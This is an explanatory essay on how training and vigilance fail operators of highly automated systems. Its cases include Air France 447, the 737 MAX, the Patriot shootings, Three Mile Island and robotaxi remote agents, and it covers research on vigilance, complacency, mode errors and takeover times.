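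The co-pilots had practised Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed at low altitude. In its final report (2012), the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that they had never practised it or flown the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Near the ground, a pilot who cannot trust the airspeed needs to climb away safely. But in cruise, holding roughly the existing nose angle and engine power would have been enough, and a sustained climb leads towards a stall. The BEA also observed that actions learnt by heart are useful only once the crew has identified the failure that calls for them.

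Strauch stresses that the many speed and stall alarms sounding together made the blocked tubes harder to identify. He also takes the accident as evidence that simulator practice with one abnormal situation may not carry over to a similar one.

Practice in cruise could well have changed the outcome, since the icing lasted only about a minute and other Airbus crews had kept control through similar episodes. But training would also have had to overcome a misleading stall warning. The system treated airspeed readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A crew could have practised stalls many times without encountering this behaviour.

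### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function left out of the manual

The pilots of Air France 447 at least knew that airspeed readings could fail. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, had never heard of the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the function that was pushing the nose down. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On Flight 610, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two accidents killed 346 people.

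Boeing had asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Pilots moving from the previous 737 took a short computer course with no simulator session. Boeing reasoned that a faulty MCAS would look like a runaway stabiliser, and 737 pilots had already learnt a drill for that failure, which was to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

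This assumes that an old response will cover a new state, which can work. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They did not know about MCAS either, but a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and after some minutes the crew switched off the stabiliser trim motor and completed the flight.

The assumption failed because the fault did not look like the one pilots had practised. A runaway stabiliser typically keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started again. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without the sensor failure and the alerts it caused.

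A description of MCAS and a simulator session on the whole pattern of symptoms would have given the Lion Air crew a much better chance, but the Ethiopian crash shows why that might not have been enough. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, and the crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB argued that correct handling, particularly of engine power, could still have saved the flight. Even if that is right, the crew had only minutes to get every step right amid false warnings. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required simulator training and also a redesign, which ended MCAS's dependence on a single sensor by comparing two and limited how often and how strongly it can act.

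A similar omission had contributed to an earlier accident, the crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in July 2013, in which three people died. The autothrottle, which manages engine power, had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. According to Strauch, Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, and the airline's managers and instructors knew no more about it than the pilots did.

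### The Patriot shootings: drill without understanding

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, which soldiers call fratricide. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were its target, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for a friendly identification signal from the aircraft but received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew were fully trained. But their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, and much less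 on spotting false alarms, and it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that crews had learnt set routines, whereas supervising the Patriot required the expertise to judge when its classification was likely to be wrong. A crew could be fast and accurate in every drill and still lack that expertise, because nothing in the drills required it to question the classification. In Hawley's view, this left people formally in charge of decisions that the machine was in effect making.

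His diagnosis suggests that more hours of the same training would have made the problem worse. If each exercise rewards a quick launch and hardly any includes a friendly aircraft that the software has misclassified, practice strengthens the habit of accepting the software's classification. Better training would have taught crews which flight paths could cause the software's rules to misclassify an aircraft, and given them practice in holding fire. The board thought that a short delay would probably have been enough, since the Tornado's path was changing and the software would have reclassified it.

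Waiting was dangerous, however, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew within that minute. Training could not have repaired the Tornado's identification equipment. Nor could it have given the battery the wider picture of air traffic that other units had, which the battery lacked because its main communications equipment was still in transit. Hawley's criticism applies to the crew's judgement, but they had to make that judgement with very little information.

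### What later reviews found unresolved

More than three decades after Bainbridge's paper, Strauch concluded that the problems it described remained unsolved, and that designers had made one of them worse by adding functions faster than companies could teach operators to use them. He cites a 2013 FAA review which found that pilots often taught themselves the automation on ordinary passenger flights. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to provide more than the regulator requires. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, but the airline whose 777 crashed at San Francisco discouraged even occasional manual flying.

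Drills can also lose their value through repetition. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators took them for signs of column separation, a harmless gap in the flow with similar symptoms, and followed the correct procedure for that condition, which was to pump harder. They did this twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, while the oil ran into a river. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake, and no one corrected it for more than 17 hours, until an employee at the site called. Strauch notes that the operators' simulator sessions had become routine over time.

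The strongest counter-evidence is aviation's safety record. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* (2025) reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and credits training with a significant part of the improvement. Better engines, navigation and collision warnings must account for some of it, and the figures do not separate these causes. But practising known faults clearly has not left pilots helpless, and airlines should not give it up.

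In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that checklists of the form "if this happens, do that" cannot cover the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. They expect unexpected events to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, so trainers will learn less from each accident that helps them prepare pilots for the next.

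## Training for kinds of failure and for surprise

Operators cannot rehearse every system state, but they can rehearse responses that suit many states. Nuclear power plants rewrote their emergency procedures on this principle after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Airlines have since tried to train pilots to handle being surprised.

### Three Mile Island

Before the accident, emergency procedures at nuclear plants were event-based. Each covered a particular fault, such as a loss of feedwater or a small leak, so operators had to identify the fault before they could choose the right procedure.

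The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, according to the President's Commission that investigated it. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure from the cooling system. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only the electrical command sent to the valve, not its position, so the operators believed it had closed.

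Two of the operators' readings seemed to conflict. The pressure in the cooling system was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators had learnt never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

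The operators could have prevented this without knowing about the valve. The temperature and pressure together showed that the coolant was boiling, which is a good reason to keep adding water whatever the cause.

### Protecting functions whatever the cause

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better emergency procedures, and reactor manufacturers reanalysed possible accidents to write guidelines for the procedures. *Task I.C*, the NRC's record of this work, dates the final guidance on preparing the procedures to September 1982.

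Symptom-based procedures start from what operators can observe. They don't abolish diagnosis. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a sequence in which operators check that the automatic safety systems have worked, follow a fixed series of questions to select a procedure, and then bring the plant to a long-term safe state. Meanwhile, they keep checking a few critical safety functions. A common scheme for pressurised-water reactors has six, in order of priority:

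1. Keep the nuclear chain reaction shut down.
2. Keep the core cool.
3. Carry heat away through the steam generators.
4. Protect the reactor vessel from cracking.
5. Keep the containment building sealed.
6. Keep the right amount of coolant in the system.

For each function, operators work through a status tree, a short set of branching questions about instrument readings that ends in a colour. Green means the function is safe, red means it is in immediate danger, and two other colours mark the stages between. For example, in *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, a set of study notes for reactor operators, core cooling is red if the main coolant pumps are off, the five hottest sensors at the core outlet read above 700°F (371°C), and the vessel's water-level gauge reads 39% or less. The operators then turn to the procedure for restoring core cooling, even if they don't know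 where the water went.

Six functions with four colours each have 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. But operators deal with the most serious colour first and, within that colour, the highest-ranked function, so there are at most 19 places to start. These are the three colours other than green for each of the six functions, plus the case in which everything is green. A crew can practise all 19, and each covers unlisted faults as well as listed ones.

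Under procedures of this kind, operators can no longer cut back the emergency water just because the pressuriser level is high. They also have to confirm that the coolant is safely below its boiling point.

### When symptoms mislead

Different accidents can produce the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* (1983), a report by the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates, warned that this could leave operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. For example, pressure and pressuriser level fall if a pipe leaks inside the containment building, if a tube bursts in a steam generator, or if a broken steam line cools the system so quickly that the coolant shrinks. Adding water is a sensible first step in each case. But a burst tube can release radioactive coolant outside the containment, so the crew also has to identify the damaged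 generator, isolate it and bring the pressure down. In some accidents, then, the crew still has to find the cause, and the symptom-based procedure gives them time to do so.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews from two plants in 38 simulator runs of difficult versions of two emergencies. In a number of runs, the crews handled parts of the situation that the procedures did not fully address, because they had formed their own picture of what was happening and planned ahead. Training at the time gave little attention to this skill. Mumaw, Swatzier and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, noted that the industry had traditionally concentrated on mastering formal procedures, and argued for teaching decision-making as well.

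Symptom-based procedures also depend on working instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the tsunami cut power to much of the control-room instrumentation, and operators had to connect car batteries to read some gauges.

It is hard to say how much the new procedures improved safety. For a wider upgrade of plant procedures, the NRC used an estimate that core melts at pressurised-water reactors would fall from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and it attributed about three quarters of the benefit to the emergency procedures. But the analysts had assumed that operators would make 30% fewer errors, so the estimate shows how much that improvement would reduce core melts, not whether it happened.

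### Evidence-based training in aviation

Airlines traditionally tested pilots every six months on a largely fixed list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on take-off. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, published a manual for an alternative called evidence-based training. The evidence comes from accident reports, flight recordings and training results, which show what goes wrong with each generation of aircraft. Trainers use this evidence to decide which topics pilots should train on and how often.

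The aim is to build eight general competencies:

- applying procedures
- communication
- managing the flight path with automation
- managing it by hand
- leadership and teamwork
- problem-solving and decision-making
- situation awareness
- workload management

A session starts with a realistic flight on which an instructor assesses the crew. The pilots then practise manoeuvres that depend on handling skill, and afterwards fly scenarios that the instructor adapts to the weaknesses seen earlier. If a crew approaches the runway too fast, an instructor under the older system might just have them repeat the approach. Under the newer system, the instructor looks for the reason. If the pilots were too busy reprogramming the flight computer to watch their speed, the instructor gives them other situations in which they have to share the work. SKYbrary's *Unexpected Events Training (OGHFA BN)* (2022)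 offers trainers practical techniques for preparing individual pilots and crews for unexpected events.

The method still includes practised manoeuvres, and it corrects the mistake of drilling engine failures while neglecting burst tyres. Its weak point is grading, because two instructors may disagree about how well a pilot solved a problem, though they would agree about a missed altitude. A good grade in one scenario also may not predict a good grade in the next. An airline cannot easily use its accident record to check whether the training helps, because fatal accidents are so rare. At the recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, an airline with half a million flights a year would expect one about every 14 years.

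### Varied and unpredictable practice

Simulator experiments can give an answer sooner. In 2018, a year after their experiment on surprise stalls, Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulator at Delft University of Technology.

Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised in the usual predictable way. An instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they then repeated the same failure under the same conditions. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For this group, the researchers varied the wind, the moment of failure and the side affected, and mixed the types of failure together. After the first attempt at each problem, the instructor explained what it had been. Both groups flew 14 practice runs in about half an hour.

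Each failure was a lesson about an aircraft that pulls to one side. When one engine loses power, the thrust from the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and ailerons (movable surfaces on the tail and wings), but only if air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots, they cannot overcome the full thrust of a single engine, and adding power makes the problem worse.

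The main test combined the practised failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to work out for themselves how to land. Nine of the ten who had practised unpredictably landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group. Of the other eight, four lost control in the air and four came down elsewhere. When they slowed to 80 knots, the pilots who had practised unpredictably were using an average of 19% of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 56% in the other group, which suggests that those who had practised unpredictably had understood the principle.

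Another test used a fault unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower. The first group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the second took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice therefore taught the pilots a good deal about uneven thrust but did not measurably improve their response to surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The pilots also took the tests right after practice, so the results don't show how long the advantage lasts.

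A later experiment in the same simulator extended the idea to automation. Forty-five non-airline pilots learnt to use an autopilot and then faced failures in it. One group heard the solution before each practice problem, a second explored without help, and a third explored with two hints per problem. In the test, where four of the six failures were new, the group with hints diagnosed 74% of the problems correctly, compared with 51% for the group that explored without help and 49% for the group that heard the solutions. All three groups did about equally well on a written test, so an airline relying on written tests would have missed the difference.

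### Too much variety too soon

Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability in the training*, found that variety in training can also do harm. They taught 76 volunteers a computer game in which players fly a spaceship and dismantle three types of mine, each with its own key sequence. One group practised one type per session, another mixed the types from the start, and a third moved gradually from separate to mixed practice.

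When the types came up in mixed order, the group that had practised them separately was slowest and made more errors in starting the sequence. But on a new type of mine, which required combining two known sequences, the players who had mixed the types from the start made the most errors and did significantly worse than those who had practised one type at a time. A week later, both differences had disappeared.

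The conflict with the Delft results may be smaller than it looks. The Delft pilots averaged more than 8,000 flying hours and were adding to existing skills, while the players were learning from nothing. The flying failures also shared a physical principle that varied practice could reveal, whereas key sequences give a learner much less to understand. If this explanation is right, trainers should teach the basic actions first and then vary the conditions, and should expect variation to help mainly where the cases share a mechanism. It is more troubling that both effects disappeared after a week, because operators may wait months or years for the event they trained for.

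### Managing the reaction to surprise

Airlines also teach pilots to manage surprise. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, distinguish surprise from startle, the brief reaction to something like the bang of a lightning strike. Surprise lasts longer and comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. People who cannot resolve the mismatch may feel that they are losing control and may lose situation awareness. Methods for managing surprise typically have pilots make sure the aircraft is under control, take a breath and look over the instruments before deciding what is wrong.

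Pilots seem to find this training useful. APS Training's *Can UPRT prepare pilots for startle, surprise and stress* describes a 2025 survey of 239 airline pilots who had learnt such a method. Of those who had since been startled or surprised in flight, 89% reported a benefit. APS sells pilot training, and the survey measured pilots' opinions rather than their performance.

### Planned failures in computing

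Large computing companies practise for failures on their live systems. Since 2006, Google has held disaster exercises in which staff cut off services or whole offices and the teams on duty have to respond. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to fix any problems. Such exercises can reveal dependencies that no one had listed, because the real system produces the consequences. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, although engineers still choose what to break. The method suits services that have spare capacity and can recover quickly. A robotaxi company could not cut power to a city's traffic lights for practice, but it could disconnect parked cars from the network or send its agents thousands of simulated requests at once.

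### How robotaxi companies train remote agents

In February and March 2026, seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. Their answers varied greatly in detail, and Waymo's were the most specific. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) lists the stages of training at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, but omits how long the course lasts and how often staff are retested.

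| Company | Before live work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | Monthly coaching; recertification every six months |
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance measures; investigation of errors |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated test cases and approval by a team leader | Random audits; coaching if an audit finds a gap |
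| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Regular training on new situations |
| May Mobility | A course of several days, simulations, certification, then supervised practice on private and public roads | Simulations based on sessions that agents could have handled better |

According to Waymo's letter, its software sends each type of request only to agents certified for that type. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. A senior Event Response Team based in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

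Waymo's simulations play back real events recorded by its fleet. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so the fleet would meet an event that happens once in ten million miles about 20 times a year. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week, so each of them would meet the event about once in 14 years. With a recording, all of them can practise it within a month. A recording also keeps the odd details that a scriptwriter would leave out. But it shows only what followed the original answer, so trainees who answer differently cannot see where their advice would have led unless the simulator can work out a different outcome.

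Operators have used some of these skills only in training. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 no agent had used it outside training. Tesla allows its agents, as a last resort, to drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. They therefore need some of the manual skill that fades without use, and Tesla does not explain in its letter how often they practise it.

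### What certification by request type covers

A certificate for each type of request shows that an agent knows the tool, the road rules and the usual right answer. It also keeps beginners away from difficult cases, and the six-monthly test lets Waymo regularly teach agents about changes in the software. This is probably the right way to train agents for frequent, clearly defined questions, though the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin suggests that it cannot prevent every error even on those.

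The certificates cover much less when the car has put the situation in the wrong category. Its software selects a question based on its interpretation of the scene, so an error in that interpretation may produce the wrong question. An agent can then answer correctly and still leave the danger in place. To prevent this, agents need practice in noticing when a question does not fit the scene, and permission to say so. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and the time measure could discourage them from looking further unless the company allows for the extra time this takes.

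Separate requests may also have a common cause. In a power cut, twenty agents could each correctly confirm that one traffic light is dark without any of them realising that the whole district has lost power. Testing agents on single requests cannot show whether the group would recognise a common cause.

The types of request also change as the software improves. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that these now make up about 6%. Engineers had taught the cars to handle these obstacles, which left the agents with a different mix of requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its staff extra training whenever their tools change or the service area grows. A company could also occasionally test agents on recordings that fit none of its categories. The scores would indicate how well agents cope with something new,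 and none of the letters includes this information.

### Whether operators should vary from the script

In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker argue that much training starts from a mistaken view of people, one that treats variation in human performance as a defect for engineers to remove. Procedures and designs rest on what they call work-as-imagined, which always differs from the work people actually do. Operators close the gap by adapting, so the variation that designers try to suppress helps keep the system running.

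Their examples include anaesthetists who received a new computerised monitor for heart operations. Its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation the staff went through a long series of steps to rearrange it, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also distinguish training that confines people to the required actions from training that extends what they can do. Like Bainbridge, they find it ironic that organisations train people to comply and then rely on them to be creative.

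Three Mile Island fits this argument quite well, since the operators did harm by obeying a rule about the pressuriser, and the crews studied by Roth and colleagues fit it even better. But adaptations can also contribute to accidents, as when the officers of the Crown Princess raised the turn limit to silence alarms. The paper is a conceptual argument and offers no test for telling useful adaptations from dangerous ones in advance. It does say that variation must stay within acceptable limits, and that organisations should keep it there by understanding the work rather than simply enforcing compliance.

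In the experiments, people applied what they had learnt to new events when they understood a mechanism that the events shared. The Delft pilots showed no clear advantage when the mechanism was different. A remote agent who has learnt how cars behave when the network fails may therefore cope with an unfamiliar network failure but be no better prepared for a flood.

Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way and what is the stupidest thing it asks them to do to make the system work. Remote agents could probably name the requests they routinely answer by working around the form, and a company could use those cases to revise the requests and the training.

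## Why a watching operator is slow to step in

Training prepares operators to act, but in a highly automated system they may have to do so after hours or weeks of watching without having to intervene. By then they may miss the signs of trouble, assume the machine is handling it, have lost track of what the system has been doing, or be wrong about which mode it is in.

### Attention to a quiet display

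In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were extensively trained and had strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which a pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for two hours. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to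 35 minutes.

A half-hour break fully restored performance. Performance also rose sharply when a telephone call an hour into the watch encouraged the observer to try harder. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because telling observers to be on high alert while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone had no effect.

Tiredness is only one possible reason for the decline. Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from its background, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one. To make the fewest mistakes, an observer should demand more evidence when signals are rare.

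Suppose the strength of each impression varies at random, and signals are on average two standard deviations stronger than non-signals. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln(r) standard deviations above the average non-signal, where r is the ratio of non-signals to signals.

| How often an event is a real signal | Real signals reported | Other events wrongly reported |
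|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer's eyesight is equally good in all three rows. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the rarest signals drops so far that the observer again catches 84% of them, but also raises a false alarm on 16% of other events. Managers who complain about false alarms therefore encourage operators to raise their threshold and miss more real signals.

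In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate found that observers' criteria for reporting a signal often become stricter during a watch. Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity also falls. Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact of experiments with very few false alarms, and some may come from lapses in which people stop paying attention altogether. A 2021 experiment found evidence of stricter criteria, lower sensitivity and more lapses.

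Real displays are busier than Mackworth's pointer, and the effect of that is unclear. In one set of experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. In another, people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In a simulation of air traffic control, 52 people watched 16 targets for two hours and took longer to notice changes as the session went on. Airline pilots' minds also tend to wander when a flight goes smoothly, as Werfelman (2014) reported in *What Were They Thinking*.

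Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. A 10% decline does not support so strong a conclusion. But Mackworth's signals came 36 times an hour, whereas the operator of a reliable plant may wait months for one, and nothing in the research suggests that rarer signals are easier to catch. Somebody also still has to notice when the alarm itself has failed. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log of readings does not ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

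### Why people check a reliable machine less

Operators can also choose to pay less attention. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the first, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For one group, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 out of every 16 malfunctions. For the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

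After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose routine varied. Overall, they caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82% in the other group. Even a routine that consistently missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions had this effect, so people seem to have responded to its consistency as well as its quality. In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

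"Complacency" is therefore a slightly unfair name. A person with three jobs has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the job a machine is already doing. The danger is that the person keeps neglecting it when the machine fails. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

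The same review describes automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, then gave them a false fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

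In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and watch, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB treated the inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining operator was watching.

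### The picture that an active controller builds up

An operator who is paying attention may still not know enough to act. Bainbridge pointed out that people controlling a process remember their predictions and decisions about it rather than raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from automation does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

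Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether operators' situation awareness depends on doing the work themselves. Participants made navigation decisions either alone or with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The program's role ranged from giving advice to making every decision. When it failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation.

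These participants still perceived the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the problem mostly to the change from active to passive processing, and less to wandering attention. If they are right, telling operators to watch more carefully will not help much. In a later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described the wider problem as an automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware of a system's state and less able to take over as the system becomes more reliable.

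Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to one side, and the autopilot held it level for several minutes. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet to about 9,500 before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the pull grow. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should monitor such unusual movements themselves and "should fail obviously", although people usually consider gradual deterioration a virtue in a machine.

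### Misreading the mode

Operators sometimes have a clear but wrong picture of the system. In a mode error, an operator takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats this as a joint breakdown, because it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in each mode.

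In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. The investigators' most plausible explanation was that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered "33" while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where it meant 3,300 feet a minute. At approach speed, an angle of 3.3 degrees is only about 900 feet a minute. The control panel showed "-33" for the vertical speed and "-3.3" for the angle.

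Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how well pilots keep track of modes. Their report for NASA (1993) includes a paper titled with a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", and an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 through tasks designed to expose gaps in their knowledge of its automation. The gaps appeared mainly in unusual situations with little time, such as an abandoned take-off, and much less in routine work, so a pilot could fly for years without discovering them.

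The automation also changes mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected height. In a later experiment, ten captains and ten first officers flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while researchers recorded their eye movements. The pilots watched speed, height and heading much more than the labels that show the automation's mode, and often failed to notice when a mode changed. Some looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the flight. More flying hours may not solve this either. In another set of simulator scenarios, pilots' performance was unrelated to their flight experience, but did depend on how they thought the automation worked.

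### Why a takeover time is not the time to understand

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. The average takeover took about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover, and when the car signalled them to take over instead of leaving them to notice the need.

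These studies usually measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, which a driver can do by reflex before understanding why it is needed. Many also use a familiar hazard, such as a stationary car ahead, where braking or changing lanes is clearly right. In an unfamiliar situation, a quick response may be wrong, as it was when a pilot of Air France 447 raised the nose.

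Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding more directly in 2017. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes from a driver's viewpoint, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. The placements improved as the scenes got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while the speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. So people needed several times the average takeover time to build an accurate picture, even on an ordinary three-lane road and without having to decide anything.

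A remote agent starts out knowing even less about the scene than a driver, who has at least been travelling in the car. The agent has to learn the layout of the road as well as the positions of the traffic. They can recover some of the missing history by rewinding the video, and a stationary car can often wait while they do. But the car's question may focus the agent on one part of the scene before they have looked at the rest. In Austin, for example, the question was only about the school bus and its signals.

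Drivers of partly automated cars have to supervise continuously and may have only seconds to act. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that these drivers are vulnerable because they remain legally and morally responsible for a system they cannot fully understand or control. The paper cites interviews with 26 professional safety drivers, who coped with defective software by braking, steering or taking over early. This gives them more time to understand the situation, but it depends on recognising where the software tends to fail.

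### Decisions too fast to check

An alert operator with an accurate picture of the system's state may still be unable to tell whether the machine's decisions are right. Bainbridge called monitoring such decisions "an impossible task". She argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more kinds of information and more exact criteria. No person can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding what is acceptable.

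She overstates the difficulty for some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A dispatcher does not need to recalculate a route to see that it crosses a closed bridge. Her argument is much stronger when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. The Patriot crew in 2003 saw a missile symbol on their screen, and nothing about it showed that the software had misclassified an aircraft.

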